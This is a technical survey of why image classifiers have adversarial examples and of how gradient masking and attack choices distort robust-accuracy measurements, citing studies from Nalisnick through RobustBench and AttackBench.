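Generative models can also give high likelihoods to inputs unlike their training data. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Density can mislead even when the model is exactly right. In a normal distribution with 3,072 independent coordinates of standard deviation 1, the density at the centre is about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample. Samples lie about 55 from the centre,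 and practically none come within 50, yet any test that rejects only low densities would accept an input at the centre. Song and colleagues noticed a related limitation in PixelCNN, which readily detected changes that lowered the likelihood but not changes that raised it.

### Dimension instead of density

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated dimension from the distances to the k nearest neighbours, as Pope and colleagues did for whole datasets, but for each image separately. If those distances are r₁ to r_k, the estimated local intrinsic dimension is

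LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

If most of a point's neighbours are at nearly the same distance, the logarithms in the formula are close to zero and the estimated dimension is high. An attacked image just off the surface should have neighbours from more than one part of the data, so its estimated dimension should be higher than a natural image's. In a two-dimensional illustration by Ma and colleagues, two points have the same kernel density but estimated dimensions of 1.53 and 4.36.

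They used these estimates to tell attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with those of a detector based on kernel density. Each figure is the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean or noisy one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Attack | Kernel density | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 64.9% | 82.4% |
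| Iterative, stops at the first mistake | 68.4% | 82.5% |
| Iterative, continues for 50 steps | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 91.4% | 98.9% |

The two iterative attacks differ only in when they stop, yet one is far easier to detect. So how unusual an attacked image looks depends partly on how far past the decision boundary the attacker continues.

But Ma and colleagues measured distances between the classifier's internal activations, not between the images themselves. For CIFAR-10, local dimension distinguished attacked images only in the last, fully connected layers, and not at the level of input pixels. Noisy images scored like clean ones, whereas PixelCNN rated almost all noisy images as unlikely. Local dimension apparently reflects the attack's effect on this particular network more than the image's position relative to the data. This would explain why Lu, Chen and Yu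 (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that the measure did not work on adversarial examples generated from another network.

### A boundary that follows the data

If adversarial examples lie just off the data, the decision boundary must pass close to almost every natural image. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Suppose that images of cats and of guacamole lie on a flat horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space. They argue that training first moves the boundary until it lies along the sheet, then bends it slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole, rather than building a vertical wall between the two groups. The network classifies everything above the boundary as a cat.

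This would be easier to learn than a winding wall because the network can use the vertical direction, in which the images barely vary. If the network's score changes steeply in that direction, shallow dimples are enough to classify every training image, but a tiny vertical move also changes the label. That move looks like noise because it is perpendicular to the direction of any real guacamole image.

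Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in networks trained on two- and three-dimensional toy data. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. The early drop matches the first phase, but the distance was already small before training, and a falling average doesn't show that the boundary has taken the shape of the data surface.

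They also split adversarial perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. To approximate the surface, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the label, while the part along the surface had hardly any effect. But the part along the surface looked more meaningful. In an attack meant to turn an "8" into a "2", it darkened the strokes that close the two loops.

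Attacks restricted to directions off the surface needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks, while attacks restricted to the surface needed much larger ones. Part of this difference follows from the number of directions available. If a network is equally sensitive in all directions and the surface has a tenth as many dimensions as the input space, an on-surface attack needs a change √10, or about 3.2, times as long as an unrestricted attack does, while an attack confined to the other directions needs a change only 1.05 times as long. The results would show that the network is especially steep off the surface only if on-surface attacks needed larger changes than attacks confined to the same number of random directions.

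In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance to the decision boundary in many directions. Starting from a CIFAR-10 test image, they found the smallest change that altered the label, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also searched for the boundary along random mixtures of these directions. Over 100 images, the distance grew slowly and smoothly with the number of directions. For ordinarily trained networks, the perturbations became visible only beyond the 50th direction. This contradicts the early idea that adversarial examples lie in small isolated pockets.

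The 50 directions also help show where adversarial examples lie, although Paiton and colleagues measured distance to the boundary, not to the data. Pope and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at no more than 26. If that is right, any 50-dimensional set of directions includes at least 24 independent ones perpendicular to the data surface. Many of the short routes to the boundary therefore probably lead off the data. But the random searches sampled only some combinations of the directions. For ordinarily trained networks, Paiton and colleagues could confirm a boundary point within the range of valid pixel values for only about 40% of the sampled directions.

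One finding by Paiton and colleagues fits the dimpled model less well. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples, which forces the boundary to turn more sharply, but Paiton and colleagues found that it made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. They measured curvature only at the boundary points they found, so there may be sharper turns elsewhere.

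### Errors on the manifold itself

Adversarial examples can also occur among inputs that the data distribution produces. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1 and 1.3 and reports that one of the networks made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet attacks restricted to the spheres still found errors close to ordinary points. Since the data cover each sphere evenly, the data density at these errors is the same as anywhere else on the sphere.

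Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier that mislabels a small constant fraction of the points on n-dimensional spheres is vulnerable to perturbations proportional in size to 1/√n. The errors are hardest to reach when they all lie in a cap at one pole. But on a sphere with n = 500 and radius 1, almost all points lie near the equator, and a cap that holds 1% of the sphere's area begins only about 0.10 above it. To begin twice as far from the equator, the cap would have to hold less than two millionths of the area, so the classifier would have to cut its error rate by a factor of more than 5,000 to become twice as robust.

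*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a classifier that makes such errors because it ignores some coordinates. Suppose it measures only the length of the first 400 of 500 coordinates. This length is about 0.89 on the inner sphere and 1.16 on the outer one, so the classifier sets its threshold halfway, at 1.03. An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the first 400 coordinates until their length is just below the threshold, and enlarge the other 100 until the point is back on the sphere. This moves the point by about 0.25, less than the gap between the spheres. A random outer point would practically never fall below the threshold, so ordinary testing would not reveal the weakness.

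These errors are avoidable, because a classifier that measures the full length of the input is always right. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of samples. It also cites evidence that this is very difficult for standard networks when the dimension is large.

Even on the spheres, though, new points that lie exactly on the manifold are far from the training data. With a million training points on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the nearest one to a new point is about 1.25 away, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

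It is also unclear how much the theorem explains about images. The spheres have only one dimension fewer than the space around them, whereas estimates of the dimension of CIFAR-10's image manifold are around 20. On a unit sphere in 26 dimensions, the cap that holds 1% of the area begins about 0.45 above the equator, nearly a third of the distance between random points. Errors would be much harder to reach on such a sphere, so if image manifolds have such low dimension, this geometry does not explain why invisible changes are enough to cause errors.

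Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors in image classifiers. An example counts only if the image's true class is still the most probable one, so they trained a separate generative model for each class. For FONTS they could also use the true generating program. They then searched over the generator's inputs z in place of the pixels:

maximise L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ) subject to |ζⱼ| ≤ 0.3 for every j.

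The resulting changes were meaningful, such as an "8" that lost its tail or a pullover that lost its collar. These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. As more data lowered the test error, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, which suggests that the examples they find are ordinary generalisation errors. The success rate of attacks on pixels hardly changed unless the networks had trained on attacked images. Success rates can hide an improvement when nearly every attack succeeds, but on face images the average perturbation size supported the same conclusion.

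Training on more samples from the data distribution corrects on-manifold errors but does little against the pixel attacks, as one would expect if those attacks produce images where the distribution supplies no samples. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that ordinary adversarial examples are a different phenomenon from on-manifold errors. The results are clearest for letters and small greyscale images. For faces, the generative models were poor, and many of the supposedly on-manifold images did not look realistic.

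### Can an attack off the data use something learned from it?

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain information about the class they imitate. Shamir and colleagues describe the experiment with two classes, cats and guacamole. The researchers train a first network on both classes and attack every training image until the network assigns it to the other class. They then train a second network only on the attacked images, each labelled as that other class. To a person, every new label is wrong. If the second network learned only what people see, it would label nearly every clean cat image as guacamole and score close to 0%. Instead, it labelled many clean test images correctly.

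Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks use "non-robust features", patterns that people do not notice but that predict the class in natural images. An attack adds another class's patterns to an image, and the second network learns them. Prach and Lampert found that a network could classify CIFAR-10 images from their thinnest components alone, which makes such patterns plausible. On this view, an attacked image may be many standard deviations from the data in a thin direction, but the classifier learned its response to that direction from the training data.

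Shamir and colleagues can explain the result without such features. Suppose clean images have height 0 and the first network's boundary passes ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images.

1. The attack lowers each cat to −2ε and raises each guacamole image to +2ε, so that both cross the boundary.
2. The second network learns to call the lowered cats guacamole and the raised guacamole cats.
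3. Its boundary must therefore pass above the lowered cats, at about −ε, and below the raised guacamole, at about +ε.
4. This is almost the first network's boundary, so the second network labels the clean images at height 0 correctly.

The experiment therefore does not show which of the two accounts is right. Transfer between independently trained networks is more informative. If both networks learn the same predictive patterns from the data, an attack on one should often fool the other. The dimpled model does not by itself explain why two networks would use the same side of the surface for cats. Shamir and colleagues call transfer their main open problem.

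Nakkiran replied to Ilyas and colleagues in the same year with adversarial examples designed not to transfer. A new network trained on these examples with the attacker's labels learned little that worked on clean images. So some adversarial examples contain useful features, while others only exploit quirks of one network. Ordinary attacks aren't designed to favor either kind.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their effects on one target feature add up.

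Gorton and Lewis trained a toy model to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. If the 100 feature directions have unit length and are spread evenly, an attack of a given size can move one feature's signal √5 (about 2.2) times as far as it could without superposition. They varied superposition by changing how many features were active at once in the training data. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

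The evidence for real networks is indirect, because Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in them. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into a small number of active features, on versions of the image classifier ResNet18. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, as expected if those versions have less superposition. In the last group of layers, clean ImageNet images activated 126 features on average, and images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. But images attacked with a single gradient step activated only 128, so an unusual number of active features is not necessary for an attack. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

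In the toy model, the attacked inputs are improbable because they combine many small activations that do not occur together in ordinary data. The model's responses to these inputs still come from features it learned. Superposition can therefore explain why attacks produce improbable inputs, and this explanation does not assume that the classifier's outputs on them are arbitrary.

### Training that stops too early

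*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which reducing the input dimension with principal component analysis did not make classifiers robust. Earlier work by the same group and by Melamed and colleagues had linked vulnerability to the gap between the number of input dimensions and the dimension of the data. The cited results are a problem for the simplest off-manifold explanation, because if the extra dimensions were the only cause, removing them should make a classifier robust.

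Haldar and colleagues suggest that the cause is slow learning in directions that are useful but along which the data varies little. In their example, wing length separates most birds from insects and varies widely, but the smallest birds overlap with the largest insects. The presence of a beak distinguishes them in those cases and hardly varies within a class. They call wing length the on-manifold direction and the beak the off-manifold one.

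Suppose the wing lengths of birds and insects overlap between −1 and 1, and the beak coordinate is +1 for birds and −1 for insects. A linear classifier with weights of 1 on wings and 1.1 on beaks labels every animal correctly, but a bird with a wing value of −1 is only about 0.07 from the boundary. If the beak weight grows to 10, that distance becomes 0.90. Training accuracy is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't indicate that training should continue.

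Gradient descent is slow to make this change because its step size has to suit the direction with the most variance. In a simple quadratic approximation, if the thin direction has a hundredth of that direction's standard deviation, the remaining error in the thin direction shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. Haldar and colleagues prove results of this kind for logistic regression and a two-layer linear network. They also report that neural networks became much more robust with longer training and with second-order optimisers, which adjust for differences in curvature, although batch normalisation reduced the gains.

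On this account, the vulnerability begins on the manifold, where the classes overlap in the directions of large variance, but an attack may still succeed by moving off the manifold. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers had the opposite problem, because weaker regularisation put too much weight on thin directions, where the data vary little. Both accounts can be right, because more weight on a thin direction helps if the classes are well separated along it and hurts if the direction adds little beyond noise.

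### Observations that would separate the accounts

Under all these explanations, an ordinary attack can produce an example off the data, so better distance measurements alone will not be enough to distinguish them. Their predictions differ more about what happens when someone changes the data or the training.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Directions that training leaves unchanged | Smaller starting weights, or removing empty dimensions, makes attacks harder |
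| Dimpled boundary | Adversarial training keeps the boundary's general shape and moves it further from the images |
| Ordinary errors on a high-dimensional manifold | Robustness improves as test error falls |
| Non-robust features | Attacks transfer, and weaken if thin directions contain no information about the class |
| Slow learning in thin directions | Longer training or second-order optimisers improve robustness without attacked images |
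| Superposition | Reducing superposition directly makes attacks harder, with the data unchanged |

Some results are evidence that particular explanations are incomplete. Principal component analysis failed to make classifiers robust, which is a problem for the first explanation, and Stutz and colleagues' pixel attacks hardly weakened as test error fell, which is a problem for the third. The dimpled boundary explanation doesn't easily account for the effects of adversarial training, since Paiton and colleagues found that this training changed which classes lie near an image as well as how far away they are. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the nearby classes became more varied.

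A dataset with a known surface, such as FONTS, would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could add a faint pattern perpendicular to the surface and vary only how well it predicts the letter. If attacks used the pattern only when it was predictive, the classifier would have learned its response from the data. If attacks used it just as much when it was random, the cause would more likely be the starting weights or overfitting. Repeating the test with pixels that never vary would separate these two causes, because overfitting requires some variation, while leftover starting weights can affect the response without it.

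## When does an attack make a classifier look more robust than it is?

An adversarial example lowers measured robust accuracy only if an attack finds it, so the measurement can be too high but not too low, as long as the attacked images are valid. The error is likely to be largest where the classifier's score is flat, saturated or noisy, which is common away from the training data. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist, but an attack that follows the gradient does not find them, as happened with the neural networks that Biggio and colleagues tested on PDF malware.

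### How a sigmoid hides the gradient

A two-class network often computes a raw score z and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The label changes at z = 0, where g = 0.5. An attack that lowers g follows the gradient

∇g = g(1 − g) ∇z.

The factor g(1 − g) shrinks rapidly as the network becomes more confident.

| Raw score z | Probability g | Factor g(1 − g) | Factor in 32-bit arithmetic |
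|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | 0 |

Once z passes about 16.6, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds g to exactly 1, so the factor becomes exactly zero. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens at about 36.7.

The effect depends on how the attack chooses its steps. If the step is proportional to the gradient, it is about 5,500 times shorter at z = 10 than at z = 0. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each component, so it still takes full-size steps at z = 10. At z = 20, however, the computed gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero and the attack never leaves its starting point. The usual cross-entropy loss has the same problem. For a correctly classified positive example, the loss is −log g and its gradient is −(1 − g)∇z, where 1 − g is about 0.000045 at z =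 10. The gradient therefore vanishes where the classifier is confident and correct, which is where attacks start.

Attacking z directly avoids this problem, because lowering z always lowers g and ∇z does not contain the vanishing factor. The same applies to the softmax, which produces the probabilities when there are more than two classes. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), on attacks against image-captioning systems, contrasts the softmax's factor p(1 − p) with a loss on raw scores, whose slope stays at −1 until the attacker's chosen word has the highest score.

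In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured how much an attack's success depends on its objective. They tested seven objectives on MNIST, including two that differed only in whether they compared probabilities or raw scores. With a randomly chosen target class and projection to keep pixel values valid, the attack found an adversarial example in 74% of cases using probabilities and 100% using raw scores. For the hardest target class, the figures were 53% and 100%. The gradient of another objective based on probabilities averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times as much. The attack minimised a weighted sum of this objective and the size of the change to the image, and no single weight worked well both near the original image and at the adversarial example.

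Defensive distillation produced the same saturation. This defence divides the raw scores by a number T, the temperature, during training but not at test time. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains that this makes the scores T times larger at test time. If training brings the divided score to 10 and T is 20, the test-time score is 200. The factor is then around 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, so it rounds to zero. Omitting the division does not move the decision boundary, because dividing a score by 20 does not change its sign. Rescaling the scores restored the gradient, and the attack worked again.

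*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training at high temperatures gives "enormous robustness" against gradient-based attacks. If the temperature is lower at test time, softmax saturation alone could produce this result, so an attack on the raw scores would be a more informative test.

### When the raw score is the problem

Attacking the raw score removes only the flatness that the sigmoid or softmax adds. The raw score may itself have a misleading gradient. Take

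z(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

This score rises by about 1 per unit of x. But its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), is negative at 47% of points, where an attack that follows the gradient would go the wrong way. Comparing the scores at x − 0.1 and x + 0.1 gives an estimated slope between 0.9 and 1.1 everywhere. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, makes the same kind of comparison in many dimensions by shifting the whole input in a random direction and then in the opposite one. Square Attack, another gradient-free method, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

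One defence on RobustBench, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so the network's output jumps whenever an activation enters or leaves that group. AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%. An evaluation with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one restart of a gradient attack reduced it to 7.40%. An attack designed for this defence reduced the robust accuracy of another network that used the defence to 0.16%.

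### Did narrower kernels make SVMs more secure?

Han and Rubinstein found that narrowing an SVM's kernel cut gradient descent's success rate at disguising a "1" as a "2" from 100% to 1.5%. They concluded that carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness makes the classifier robust to this attack without loss of accuracy. The classifier's boundary would have to be further from the data to make it more secure in general.

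In the simplest case, the boundary does not move. Put one malicious sample at 0 and one legitimate sample at 5, with no constant term:

g(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 5)²).

The boundary is at x = 2.5 for every γ, so an attack that starts at x = −1 always needs to move 3.5 to the right. With γ = 0.01, the malicious sample pushes it left with a slope of 0.020 and the legitimate one pulls it right with a slope of 0.084, so it moves right and evades. With γ = 1, the push is 0.74 and the pull is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The part of the gradient that leads to the other class has vanished, though the gradient as a whole has not, so the attack moves left and never evades, even though the classifier is exactly as easy to evade as before.

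The logarithm of the ratio of the two bumps is

γ(25 − 10x),

a straight line that falls to the right from any starting point, and more steeply for a narrower kernel. This is why Han and Rubinstein's attack on the ratio of two class scores works when both scores are positive. On SVMs trained on all ten digits, they tried values of γ from 0.01 to 10, and it succeeded every time. For γ = 0.5, the average change was 17.8, as much as turning about 18 pixels from black to white. Plain descent had needed an average of 39.4 in its successful attacks at γ = 0.05. These figures come from different attacks, so they do not prove that the narrower kernel was weaker. But most of its apparent robustness was clearly due to the gradient.

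It remains unclear whether a narrow kernel protects the two-class SVMs behind the 1.5% figure or only misleads gradient descent. In these SVMs, one class's score is minus the other's, so the ratio is always −1 and has no gradient for an attack to follow. Han and Rubinstein also stopped each attack after 30 steps, because larger changes would be obvious to a person. A search without gradients could settle the question. It would move in a straight line from each "1" towards several training images of a "2", find where the label changes, and then shrink the change as far as possible while keeping the wrong label. The narrow kernel would probably offer some real protection if it required larger changes than a broad one, but would only have misled gradient descent if the changes were similar. A real SVM has many support vectors, so its boundary can move as γ changes, and both effects may contribute.

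Some kernel classifiers may really be robust. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, 2026) compared kernel classifiers with neural networks on several image datasets. They used AutoPGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size, and SPSA as a check for masking. On multi-class tasks, kernel classifiers kept up to 40 percentage points more accuracy under attack than ordinarily trained networks. They also estimated the smallest change that would cause a misclassification for each of 388 pictures of clothing. For the median picture, fooling a kernel classifier with no special training took a larger change than fooling an adversarially trained network.

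SPSA revealed masking in only one type of classifier, an approximation to kernel methods that uses random features. However, SPSA estimates the slope of the same score, so in the example above with γ = 1 it would also move left. It can detect a broken or noisy gradient, but not a smooth score that slopes away from the nearest error. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a flatter loss surface may explain the robustness of kernel classifiers, but one would also expect a flatter surface if the attacks were getting stuck.

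### Why evaluators combine attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defences from a single conference relied on gradient masking, which made them look more robust than they were. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. When a defence contained an operation without a useful gradient, they ran the operation as usual but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

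An attack tailored to one defence takes time to develop and is hard to standardise. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists them as AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, AutoPGD with a difference-of-logits-ratio loss, Fast Adaptive Boundary, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

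The difference-of-logits-ratio loss does not depend on the scale of the scores:

−( z_y − max z_k ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, the maximum is over the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the scores are 12, 2 and −3, and the first class is correct, the loss is −10/15. Multiplying all the scores by 20 leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged, so the score scaling that defensive distillation relies on has no effect.

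AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so RobustBench also invites attacks adapted to particular defences. The table shows four networks, each built by adding a component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations of a feature around its mean, which flattens the network's response near that mean. The neural ODE block is a layer defined by a differential equation.

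| Network | Original network | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, every addition to the original networks seemed to improve robustness, by between 1.0 and 4.7 points, but better attacks eliminated all of these gains. AutoPGD with BPDA eliminated MeanSparse's gains on both CIFAR-10 and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. AutoAttack together with AutoPGD attacks computed on the original network eliminated the neural ODE network's gain. The original networks did not face the same extra attacks, so the additions may not have made them less robust, but no evidence remains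 that the additions helped.

Bugs and poor settings can also make an attack fail. In 2022 Pintor and colleagues proposed six indicators that automatically check an attack's run for signs of failure, such as unavailable gradients, or an adversarial example that was found but discarded in favour of a later input that the classifier labels correctly. An evaluator can then fix the attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.

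### How far estimates of the same network differ

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which tests the attacks themselves. It ran 102 attacks against nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack had the same query limit, with each forward or backward pass through the network counted as one query. AttackBench records the best adversarial example found during the run rather than the last input. For each attack, it plots robust accuracy against ε and compares the area under this curve with the area under the lowest curve that all the attacks achieve together. The resulting score, optimality, is 100% if the attack matches that lowest curve.

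AutoPGD scored 90.9% optimality on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Suppose a network has 90% clean accuracy, and the best attacks reduce its average robust accuracy over the tested range of ε to 30%. An attack with 90.9% optimality would give an average of about 35%, and one with 26% optimality would give about 74%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, so a paper that names only the attack omits much of what determines its result.

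The differences are much smaller with strong, well-implemented attacks. Scionis and colleagues evaluated 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They built sets of attacks that look for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification. They chose the attacks using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. For those 13 networks, the table compares AutoAttack with their largest set, which uses up to 12,000 queries per image. A positive average difference means their set found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did.

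| Limit on the change | Average difference | Largest gap for one network (AutoAttack, new set) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value | −0.2 points | 32.2%, 33.1% |
| Euclidean length of the change | 1.5 points | 20.3%, 15.5% |
| Sum of the changes to all pixel values | 0.6 points | 34.5%, 32.0% |

Under the limit most researchers use, which caps the largest change to any pixel value, the two sets of attacks agree to within a point. More gradient attacks of this kind would probably find few additional adversarial examples under that limit. But all the attacks in the new set follow gradients, so gradient masking could make them all fail. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the new set cannot faithfully evaluate defences that rely on masking or on operations without a gradient.

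They also found that rankings depend on ε. When they varied the limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking under AutoAttack. Even at a single ε, a ranking compares upper bounds on robust accuracy, so a network with 60% accuracy under attack could still have lower true robust accuracy than one with 55%.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether an evaluator can learn more from the course of an attack than from its final result. Durgule trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, and attacked them using projected gradient descent with 20 steps and three restarts. At ε = 0.2, a network trained against changes of up to 0.1 had 8.35% robust accuracy, and one trained against changes of up to 0.2 had 68.24%. But their average loss followed similar curves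 during the attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that such curves are not a reliable way to distinguish levels of robustness.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were also similar (72.98% and 75.26%). The gradient directions are more informative. Successive gradients at the start of the attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 in the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 in the other network. Gradients that keep changing direction can be a sign of masking, but here they occurred in the network that was more robust at ε = 0.2. Durgule used only one type of attack, so the study does not show how much of the 68.24% would remain under a different one.

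### What the top of the leaderboard means

A network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million synthetic images, tops RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. In July, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust networks on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. Researchers may have stopped submitting networks, so the lack of newer entries doesn't necessarily mean that robustness has stopped improving.

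A robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images means that the attacks found no adversarial example within 8/255 for 7,371 of them. For the other 2,629, the network misclassified the original image or an attack succeeded. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 73.71%, and a new attack could lower the measured figure.

### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can look for masking by changing the attack and seeing whether robust accuracy falls. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a 2026 defence paper, used three such checks, each of which rules out a different failure: it varied the number of steps from 1 to 200, varied ε from 2/255 to 64/255, and compared attacks with and without access to the network.

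| Check | Failure it can rule out | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | The search stopped too early | A search stuck on a plateau or at a local maximum |
| More random restarts | An unlucky starting point | A score that misleads the attack from almost every start |
| Larger ε, until accuracy reaches zero | An attack that fails whatever the limit | An attack that fails only at small ε |
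| Gradient-free attack | A broken or noisy gradient | A smooth score that slopes the wrong way, or errors that need more queries |
| Transfer from another network | Errors hidden by the target's own gradient | Errors that the other network does not share |

The number of restarts needed depends on how often a single restart succeeds. If 5% of starting points lead to an adversarial example, 20 restarts have a 64% chance of finding one, and 100 restarts have a 99.4% chance. If no starting point leads to one because the gradient through the sigmoid rounds to zero throughout the perturbation set, restarting does not help.

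For large ε, the evaluator knows in advance what a working attack should achieve. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, which is correct for only one of the ten equally common classes in CIFAR-10, so no classifier can have more than 10% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5. If an attack leaves accuracy at 40%, it has missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

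A transfer test suggests masking when an attack computed on another network beats a direct attack on the target, because the direct attack uses more information about the target and should do at least as well. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that transferred attacks had almost no effect on an object detector while direct ones had a large effect, and treats this as evidence against masking. But a failed transfer can also mean that the two networks have little in common. Liu and colleagues' attacks on ResNet-50 fooled one transformer less than 8% of the time, although nothing suggests that the transformer was robust. The best source for a transfer test is a network closely related to the target, such as the same network without the defence, which is how evaluators exposed the neural ODE network.

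## Which successful attacks should count as errors?

An attack can also make a classifier look less robust than it is. The usual evaluation counts an attack as successful if the classifier's label for the altered input differs from the true label of the original. But the original label may no longer apply, because the altered input may belong to another class, show nothing recognisable, or describe an object that cannot exist. The evaluation then records an error that the classifier may not have made.

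The simplest case is a programming mistake that lets the attack exceed the perturbation limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack that ran for 20 rounds with a limit of 8/255 per round. Each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy to nearly zero. With the limit applied correctly, Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100, but on a stronger version of the defence, so the difference is not due to the mistake alone. An evaluator can catch this mistake by measuring the largest change between the original and final images. Images that are within the limit but no longer clearly show their original class are harder to judge.

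### What to compare the prediction with

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by which label they compare with the classifier's label for the altered input. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered input, h the classifier's label and c the true label.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
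| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

Benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition to measure robust accuracy. All three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Some researchers use a stricter definition, which requires h(x′) to differ from both c(x) and c(x′).

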